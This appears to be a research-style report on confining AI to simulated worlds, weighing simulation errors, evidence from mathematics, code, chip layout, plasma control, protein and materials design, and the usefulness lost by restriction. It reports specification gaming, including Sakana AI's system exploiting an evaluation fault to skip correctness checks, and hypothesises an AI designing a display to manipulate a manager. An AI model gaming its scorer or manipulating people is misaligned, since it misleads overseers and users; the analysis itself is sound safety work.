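A simulator can also mislead by omitting something that matters, even if all its equations are correct. One forum proposal would confine an AI's goal to a region of space. It assumes a world model that is already divided into regions. People draw a boundary around one region, such as a warehouse full of construction robots, and describe what they want there as a simple program. For a fusion plant, the program would take in water and put out helium and electricity. In a copy of the model, they replace everything inside the boundary with this program. The AI then looks for robot actions that make the real region behave like the copy.

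A critic asked why the AI would build a fusion plant rather than a battery and a leaking balloon, which together also produce electricity and helium. People could rule this out by demanding a century of output, but then they would also have to limit the radiation, because the AI plans only for the warehouse and its model contains nobody outside who could fall ill. The critic also listed toxic chemicals, waste heat and electromagnetic interference. People can add a limit for each danger they think of, but then they are doing much of the design work themselves.

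Another participant suggested smaller tasks, such as designing the plant's electrical substation as a plain warehouse-like building of given dimensions. People and other AIs would review every result, and a separate AI would occasionally slip in a sabotaged design to keep the reviewers attentive. The critic replied that a real building always has some special requirement, such as a steep roof for heavy snow or shielding to protect sensitive electronics next door.

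Human designers obey many constraints that nobody states. In the 2018 discussion of toy worlds, the sceptic pointed out that this common sense makes the search much smaller and would not carry over into a virtual world by default. Lehman and colleagues report that evolutionary search found a lens system that met the formal specification and was twice as good as earlier solutions, but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, because no optical engineer would have needed one.

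Some of these constraints come from experience with real machines. A forum commenter who had worked in manufacturing described a robot that loaded parts into a cutting machine, where a stream of coolant washed away the metal chips. If the coolant hose was slightly misaligned, chips built up over several hours until the robot could no longer place the part correctly. Vibration could move the hose, or someone could bump it during an inspection. The commenter thought simulating the chips accurately might be intractable.

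### Varying and combining simulations

Better simulators would reduce all these problems, but they are hard to write. *WorldSolver* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write physics simulators that run, look right and obey physical laws. The best two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 48.7% and 46.7% overall. Most remedies are therefore ways to get more reliable results from imperfect simulators.

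Developers can score each design in many versions of the simulation, with slight changes to the friction, the water temperature or the solver's grid. A design that depends on one exact error will then lose most of its advantage. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) applied a small test of this kind in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to reduce the strain in a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The model could set about 1,650 values but had only 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original stent.

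Its best design had 32% less strain than the original in the most strained bends. To check how much of such a gain could be an artefact of the solver's grid, the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and simulated them again. The scores changed by at most 0.003, far less than the improvement of about 0.05. The gain was therefore not an artefact of one particular grid, but the test could not detect an error shared by every version of the simulation.

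Varied simulations, like davidad's set of world models, cannot help with anything they all leave out, such as the metal chips. The commenter from manufacturing thought the method was reasonable for training robot controllers but wasn't sure that anyone could verify mechanical designs as reliably as software.

Averaging several independently written solvers reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose four solvers have independent errors, each with standard deviation 1. The design with the highest average score out of a million then has a true value of about 4.3, compared with 3.4 with one solver. If half of the error variance comes from assumptions that all four share, the true value drops to about 3.8, and adding more solvers could raise it only to about 4.0. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures in this way but do not test it.

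Developers can also penalise disagreement:

score = average of the solvers − λ × standard deviation between them

If a fault in one of four solvers gives a design 50 points and the other three solvers give it 0, the average is 12.5 and the standard deviation is about 21.7. When the design's score is the average minus λ times the standard deviation, setting λ = 1 gives about −9. If all four solvers have the same fault, they don't disagree, so the design isn't penalised. Neural networks trained on the same records are especially likely to share mistakes.

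Physical laws provide a check that needs no second simulator. Passive neutron optics cannot concentrate a beam beyond a known limit, so Ding and Do reject any design whose simulated intensity exceeds that limit by more than 10%. They apply this check only to maximisation tasks. In their other tasks, the AI has to match the measurements of a hidden design, so an error that inflates the intensity doesn't help it. A heat exchanger firm could likewise ask for a design that transfers 50 kilowatts instead of as much heat as possible, and reject any design that appears to create energy.

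### Staying near known designs

A search is less likely to reach a solver's weak spots if it stays close to designs that engineers have already built and measured. Developers of language models often do something similar by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new distribution P has moved from a reference distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an older program produces a certain faulty design once in a million attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but if the fault adds a million points to the design's score, the average score rises by about 10,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, an AI can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, a divergence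 that small can't improve it noticeably.

Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, divides the squared change in each probability by the original probability. In the same example it is about 100, so a limit on it would rule out the faulty design. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw, which proved that such a limit bounds the gap between score and true quality if the two are correlated under the reference distribution. The commenter called the method quite restrictive because it will probably help only when the reference program is already capable. A firm that wants a slightly better version of an existing exchanger can accept that restriction more easily than one that wants a new kind.

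### Checking with a slower simulation

A firm can use a fast solver for the search and a slower, more accurate one to check the best designs it finds. In the example with normal errors, suppose the engineers take the hundred designs with the highest simulated scores and measure their true quality exactly. The best of the hundred has a true quality of about 4.6 on average, compared with 3.4 for the design that the fast solver ranked first. The check also catches designs that scored well only because of a fault in the fast solver, as long as they have not filled all hundred places.

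Starostina and colleagues tried this with one of their earlier stent designs. In the two-hour simulation, which covered only the stent's expansion, their design had 25% less strain than the original. The slower simulation also included crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto a balloon before a doctor inserts it, and modelled how damage builds up in the metal. This simulation took 17 hours for the original and 39 for their design. In it, their design had 14% less strain than the original and 63% less damage at its most damaged spot.

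A little over half of the improvement remained in the slower simulation, which used a different magnesium alloy that may account for part of the change. The slower simulation also revealed problems that the fast one could not have shown. The new design needed about 16% more force to crimp, neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped, and slightly more of its metal passed the damage level at which tiny holes begin to merge. This was a single design from a very short search and was not physically tested, so the result can't be used to estimate how much of a simulated gain is real in general.

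The slower simulation works as a check because the AI never had access to it. If developers trained the AI on the slower simulation's results, the search would start to exploit that simulation's errors too, and the engineers would need another check. Tests on physical prototypes are the best check, and how often simulated results pass them differs greatly between fields.

### More accuracy can mean less safety

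An accurate simulation of the machine shop would include the person who bumps the hose, and an accurate ten-year forecast for an exchanger would include the crew that cleans it and the manager who sets their budget. Adding these people would close part of the simulation gap, but the proposal deliberately left people out of its simulations.

If the simulated manager decides how often to clean the exchanger, an AI can raise its score by influencing that decision. It might add a display that exaggerates every small loss of heat, so the manager orders a cleaning each week. The search has then selected the design for its effect on a person. No real person has been manipulated yet, but the more realistic the simulated manager is, the more likely the display is to work on a real one. An AI that trains in such a simulation can also learn how managers behave, which defeats the purpose of filtering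 its training data.

Learned simulators can include people without anyone intending it, because factory video shows the workers as well as the machines. In one forum exchange, a participant hoped to prevent an AI from distinguishing real tasks from simulated ones. A critic replied that the simulator would then have to contain every pattern in reality that the AI understood, and that such a simulator would itself be worryingly intelligent.

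Developers can avoid some of this by representing people as fixed disturbances. In the simulation, the hose moves a few centimetres at random times and somebody cleans the exchanger every 6 to 18 months, whatever the design. Since the design cannot change what anyone does, the AI cannot improve its score by influencing people. Fixing people's behaviour makes the simulation less accurate, because a real crew would probably put off cleaning an exchanger that took a whole day to open. When engineers inspect the design, they can judge whether a crew would do that.

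This compromise works for a heat exchanger because people's reactions affect its performance only slightly. It would not work for a city's transport system, where the main question is how millions of passengers will respond to new routes.

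## In which fields have results found in simulation worked in reality?

Some fields are much easier to simulate accurately than others. Engineers, for example, can simulate a heat exchanger much better than they can simulate passengers choosing a bus. In at least six fields, people already use AI to search for answers that a computer scores. Some of these AI systems are small networks that can do only one thing, and others are general language models already trained on much of the internet. Nobody built them to test the safety proposal. They show how useful this kind of search can be, but not that a more capable system would stay confined.

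The evidence from mathematics dates from late 2026. Most of the evidence from the other five fields dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better than the figures suggest.

### Formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, a proof checker takes the place of the simulated world. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, the AI searches for a proof and a small program called the kernel checks it. The score is pass or fail. The proof is itself the result, and nothing has to be built from it, so physical effects such as friction cannot spoil it.

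The statement of the theorem can still be wrong. In Lean, subtracting 1 from the natural number 0 gives 0, so the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n fails at n = 0, where the left side equals 1. An AI trying to settle a carelessly written conjecture might refute it with a case like this, which would teach mathematicians nothing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a test from 68 open problems whose solutions Lean can check. It took 50 of the formal statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18, and it warns that errors may remain.

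In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had learned from proofs that Lean accepted, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days.

By 2026, AI companies were working on open research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model had produced most of them by a single fixed procedure, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for an average result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result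 cost $100 to $1,000. They report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

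Errors soon appeared in the results without Lean proofs. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one had undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

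Even a valid Lean proof certifies less than people may assume. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two differ. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

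Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a school-level example. A user asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The kernel had checked a sound proof of the theorem, but not the user's argument.

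They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is mistaken. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. This matters for the simulated-world proposal because a written explanation is an extra output that the checker has not scored. The explanation could contain mistakes, or in principle persuasion, even when the formal proof beside it is correct.

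The most thorough check so far followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof ran to 17 million lines. A day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

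1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was identical to the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A Lean source file can run code while a computer compiles it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers therefore worked on an inert export of the proof, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files. The same precaution would suit a proof from an untrusted AI.

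Fewer people have vetted the statements of other famous problems. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists had to check that the theorem in about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it on 10 November, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof does not cover the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts.

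AI has also become much faster at checking mathematics that people have already done. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in 2026 to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 small, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

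Mathematicians still have to understand the results. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says the result simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work by removing several technical difficulties. Yet nobody had finished checking the proof by late November, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

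### Algorithms and code

A computer can score a program by running it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for programs that score well. A language model proposes changes to a program, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

Some scores are as conclusive as a proof. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers) with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm this by writing out the algebra.

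A test in Google's data centres was closer to the heat exchanger example. Google's scheduling software decides which machine runs each job. A bad choice can fill a machine's memory while leaving its processors idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule in a simulator that replayed records of past workloads. Google then deployed the best rule across its data centres, and measurements there agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because it is short enough for engineers to read.

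When the aim is faster code, each attempt can be timed on the real machine instead of in a simulator. AlphaEvolve looked for faster ways to divide up the matrix calculations that train Google's Gemini models, and timed each attempt on the chips that would run them. The developers collected examples of these calculations from real use, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new code ran 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

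Careless scoring causes failures here too. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI that wrote code for graphics processors, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the code did not work. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation program, which let it avoid the correctness check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports similar exploits in tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. If the scoring program tested a condition only at selected points, for example, the search could find an answer that broke the condition between them.

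The newest claims are more theoretical. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The company released the AI's output for experts to examine. Such a result is about how running time grows as problems get larger, so even if it is correct, the algorithm behind it could be slower than existing software on every problem anyone needs to solve.

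### Chip layout

A computer chip contains large ready-made blocks, such as units of memory, which designers call macros. Their positions determine how long the wires between them must be. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) at Google, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network to place macros one at a time. After placing the last one, it received a reward that a computer could calculate quickly:

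reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the parts fill an area, and λ and γ set the weight of each. The network output a list of positions, and Google's engineers then ran slower software to complete the layout and calculate its timing and power use. According to the paper, the network produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months.

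The layouts passed the most demanding real test, since Google manufactured the chips and put them in its data centres. The company said in 2024 that the method, by then called AlphaChip, had placed 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in another and 25 in a third. In the third, the wires were 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by Google's own engineers. But wire length is part of the reward, so the figure is weaker evidence than a comparison of the finished chips' speed or power would be.

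Researchers dispute whether the neural network did better than other methods would have. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not published and tested it on public chip designs. The method usually did worse than a commercial program and than simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones. They also found that the quick reward poorly predicted the quality of the completed layout. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, drew on these and other results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) to argue that Google had not supported its main claims.

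Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the network's preliminary training on other chips, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested the network on older kinds of chip. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was central to the original claim. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and kept it in print with an addendum.

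Neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter. Google has working chips, but its comparisons use confidential designs, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Anyone can repeat the critics' comparisons, but Google says the version they tested was badly trained. The simulated-world proposal doesn't depend on which side is right, because simulated annealing is also a search against a computed score. The finding about the quick reward matters more, since it means the slower software did much of the sorting of good layouts from bad ones.

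### Plasma control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, away from the walls at temperatures of millions of degrees. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation to control the 19 coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The simulator solved equations for the plasma's shape and electric current, and the network earned reward for keeping both close to chosen targets.

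The network trained in simulation worked on the real tokamak without any further training, reading the machine's sensors and setting the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. In one experiment, the edge of the plasma was typically within 0.8 centimetres of its target, about 3% of half the vessel's width. In another, the network held two separate plasmas in the machine at once for a fifth of a second.

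It helped that the researchers varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training and discouraged the network from entering conditions that the simulator modelled badly. Control also has an advantage over design, because a controller can correct errors as it runs, while a heat exchanger built with channels of the wrong width can't be adjusted. If the simulator slightly misjudges how the plasma will respond, the error shows up in the next sensor reading, and the network can correct it a ten-thousandth of a second later.

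Physicists cannot yet write equations that cover everything a tokamak does. Safe shutdowns are especially hard to simulate because falling current and temperature can set off several instabilities. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines physical equations with a neural network trained on 311 earlier runs of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Only five of those runs were in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a power plant. The researchers used the model to plan gentler shutdowns, and experiments confirmed a statistically significant improvement. The model also made useful predictions when they raised the current by 20%, although that is a small change compared with moving to a different machine.

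In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would work with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a new tokamak that the company planned to start in 2027. Until then, the controllers can learn only from simulations of SPARC. This makes it a harder test than Lausanne, where physicists could use decades of measurements to correct their simulator.

### Protein design

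A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so researchers want to design new proteins, called binders, that attach to a chosen target. The simulation is mostly a learned model, such as AlphaFold, which predicts how a sequence will fold and fit against the target and gives a confidence score. The search looks for sequences with high-confidence predictions and outputs a list of amino acids. A laboratory then makes the protein and measures whether it binds.

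Before 2022, researchers often tested tens of thousands of protein designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% worked. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, tested fewer than a hundred designs for each of five targets and reported a success rate of 19%. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, adjusted sequences directly to improve AlphaFold's prediction. Their success rate averaged 46% across 12 targets, ranging from 10% to 100%.

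Those rates come from the groups that developed the methods. A broader collection gives a lower one. Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, gathered laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets and found that 11.6% worked. If every design had the same independent chance, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one binder:

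1 − (1 − 0.116)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Antibodies have been more difficult to design than simple binders. Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in 2025 that about 16% of its designed antibodies bound to their targets, and that testing 20 or fewer designs per target produced a binder for half of 52 targets. The successes cluster on the easier targets, so a laboratory with a hard target might test 20 designs and find no binder.

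Optimising too hard against a learned predictor can produce protein sequences that score well but fail in the laboratory. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) started with proteins optimised for AlphaFold's confidence, most of which did not dissolve when made in a laboratory. The researchers kept the predicted shapes but used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 such proteins, 73 dissolved and 50 assembled as intended. BindCraft similarly redesigns the parts of each binder that don't touch the target.

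Binding is also only the first property a medicine needs. A structure predictor doesn't score whether the body will tolerate the protein, how long it will last in the blood or whether blocking the target will help a patient.

### New materials

Chemists looking for new crystals usually start by calculating energies. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to pick out promising crystals and a slower quantum calculation to check their energies. The resulting list included 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with the compounds already known, of which about 381,000 remained stable when compared with the other new compounds as well.

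Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, about 0.2% of the shorter list. This isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use.

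The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, tried to make predicted materials with robots that mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 successes from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

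Their main objection is that the simulation's energy calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal, where each kind of atom has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share positions at random. A computer may therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when the furnace actually produces a disordered one that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this had happened in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. The robots' software made the mistake harder to notice, because it looked for the predicted structure in the X-ray pattern and did not consider the disordered one.

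In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft used a network called MatterGen to design crystals with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. The property prediction was fairly good, but the atoms were partly disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that chemists had already reported this compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

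Better energy calculations would not fix all of this. A crystal can be stable even if there is no known way to make it, and a calculation for a perfect crystal at absolute zero leaves out much of what happens in a furnace. Several groups have responded by building more automated laboratories, and Google DeepMind has announced one planned for Britain in 2026.

### How completely can a computer score the answer?

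The table puts the six fields in order, starting with the one where a computed score leaves the least to find out.

| Field | What the computer scores | What it leaves out | Result outside the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Whether a proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether people can learn from the proof | Verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long |
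| Algorithms and code | Correctness on test cases, and speed | Untested inputs and changes in workload | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Chip layout | Wire length quickly; timing and power slowly | Faults in manufacture | Working chips, but a disputed advantage over older methods |
| Plasma control | The plasma's shape and current | Many instabilities and damage to the walls | Shape accurate to about 0.8 cm in one experiment |
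| Protein design | Predicted fold and fit | Actual binding and effects in the body | 11.6% of 3,766 designs worked |
| New materials | Energy of a perfect crystal | Disorder, recipes and usefulness | 41 claimed successes, none of them new according to critics |

The proposal is most useful for fields near the top. Mathematicians can rely on a proof once people have confirmed the statement, so the AI needs no feedback from the real world. In fields towards the bottom, researchers can use the computed score only to choose what to test. This is acceptable for protein designers, because a laboratory can test a hundred sequences cheaply and one good binder may be enough. But they improve their predictors by training them on laboratory results, which lets real-world data influence the score again.

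This order does not rank the fields by safety, because the systems that best demonstrate the usefulness of a computed score are mostly not the ones closest to the proposed restrictions. The impressive recent results in mathematics and code came from general language models trained on human writing. The networks that placed macros, controlled the plasma and proposed crystals learned from chip designs, simulations and atomic structures instead, which makes them much closer to Hubinger's STEM AI.

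Mathematics is the field where developers could most easily train a network without human prose, using only formal statements and a proof checker that accepts or rejects each proof, and see how far it got. AlphaProof was a partial step, but it began as a language model trained on a large amount of code and mathematical text. It is still unknown how much of the success of 2026 depended on that kind of training.

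## How much usefulness would be given up?

A developer who only wants proofs could keep an AI from learning about people and lose fairly little usefulness. The same restriction would make an AI much less useful for computer design, because that work involves factories, suppliers and customers. Estimates of the performance penalty range from nothing to nearly all of an AI's usefulness, partly because people define performance differently.

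### Slower training or fewer uses

On 25 December 2022, the forum user Noosphere89 claimed in *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* that developers could confine an AI with no performance penalty by using davidad's method, which combines deterministic computing with data that pass the octopus test. Noosphere89 added in the comments that even selfish developers would adopt confinement if it had so little downside.

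Davidad had made a narrower claim, about computing speed. When thousands of processors train a network together, a deterministic program has to combine their results in a fixed order, so some processors wait for others to finish. Letting each processor update the network as soon as it finishes is faster, but the result then depends on timing. In the discussion of *Side-channels*, davidad said that developers already avoid the faster method in large training runs, because a fixed order makes it easier to reduce communication between machines. Requiring determinism would therefore add little delay to those runs.

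If determinism made a 50-day training run take 51 days, the finished network would still design heat exchangers just as well. Removing everything about factories from its training data might not slow the run at all, but the firm could no longer use the network to check whether a supplier could make the design.

One commenter described this second kind of loss by comparing two teams. Team A has an AI that understands people and their technology, economy and language, while Team B's AI has no knowledge of them. Team A's AI can do many tasks that Team B's cannot, so Team B is at a disadvantage however fast its computers run.

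Another commenter ranked possible uses by how much the AI would need to know. An AI can do theoretical mathematics without knowing anything about the world. To cure cancer, it needs to know a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology, and to win a war or an election, it needs to know how human society works. Noosphere89 accepted that elections and wars were much more dangerous subjects than cancer, but thought that technology was reasonably safe, like the game of Go, and that developers might even be able to teach an AI about the economy safely.

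The commenter who compared the two teams replied that this contradicted the octopus test. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and so would the clothing industry if people lived underwater. An AI that knows about either industry has learned something about the real world that the test is supposed to keep from it.

### Designing a faster processor

The same commenter then asked how such an AI could design a faster CPU. It would need detailed knowledge of how existing factories work, which tools are available and how compilers work. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working CPU, and ideally a conversation with the engineers about which compromises they would accept. A fully capable AI might also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought that at best a few extremely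 narrow parts of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics. Noosphere89 conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a confined AI could do.

Dividing the project into eight tasks gives a rough idea of what would survive.

| Task | What people must supply | Can a simulation score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what buyers need | Interviews, prices and forecasts | No |
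| Choosing the architecture, such as the size of the fast memory | Recordings of real programs | Mostly |
| Designing adders and other arithmetic circuits | Size and speed of the available logic gates | Yes |
| Proving that circuits do what they should | A formal specification | Yes |
| Placing and wiring the parts | The factory's design rules | Mostly |
| Improving the compiler | The chip's instruction set and sample programs | Mostly |
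| Improving the manufacturing process | Measurements of test chips | In part |
| Building the factory | Land, permits, suppliers and builders | No |

A simulation can do all or most of the scoring for five of the eight tasks, which is more than a few narrow cases. But most of the five would fail the octopus test. Recordings of real programs reveal what people use computers for, and design rules reveal what their factories can make. Only the two tasks marked "yes" need almost no information about people, and even the speed of a logic gate depends on real physics. In this example, requiring a simulated score therefore gives up much less usefulness than also withholding knowledge.

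Engineers already use AI for one of these two tasks. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2021) at the chip company Nvidia trained a neural network to design adders. The network changes one connection point in a diagram of the circuit, ordinary design software turns the diagram into logic gates, and the resulting size and delay determine the reward. Nvidia reported that one of the network's 64-bit adders was 25% smaller than the best from a leading commercial tool at the same speed, and that Nvidia's Hopper graphics chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. The network designed its adders without any information about who would buy the chip, but adders are a small part of a processor.

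Some invented numbers show how much the remaining work matters. Suppose a new CPU takes 48 months, with 18 months of work that a simulation can score, 18 months of other engineering and business, and 12 months of making and testing chips. If one stage follows another and an AI does its share 100 times faster, the totals are:

restricted AI: 18/100 + 18 + 12 ≈ 30 months

unrestricted AI: 36/100 + 12 ≈ 12 months

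The restricted AI finishes 18 months later, although it is just as fast at the tasks it can do. If the firm also used today's AI assistants to halve the other engineering and business work, the total would fall to about 21 months. Making the restricted AI 1,000 times faster instead would save only about five more days.

The calculation leaves out some of the penalty. People have to write a specification for each task and pass results from one task to the next. An AI with access to the whole project might also find improvements that no separate search could. For example, it might choose a slower but smaller adder to make room for a larger memory.

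Physical limits would slow an unrestricted AI too. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* describes a scenario in which AI makes engineering work in chip factories 100 to 1,000 times faster and helps train more technicians. The factories would still need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML can make about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and its specialised suppliers limit how fast it can expand. If these limits hold, a better chip design would reach customers slowly whether or not the AI that produced it was restricted, so the restriction would matter less.

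### Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI

Hubinger judges each proposal in his survey on its safety and on two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He includes both because doing nothing would also be safe but would not reduce the danger from AIs that other people build.

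For STEM AI, he thinks training competitiveness depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Elsewhere in the survey, he notes that training an AI by trial and error could be expensive when its environment is hard to simulate or involves the real world. An exchanger network avoids that expense because a solver can generate the network's practice problems and check its answers.

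A broader research system would lose the head start that general models get from human writing. How much that would matter is still unknown, even after the 2026 results in mathematics and code.

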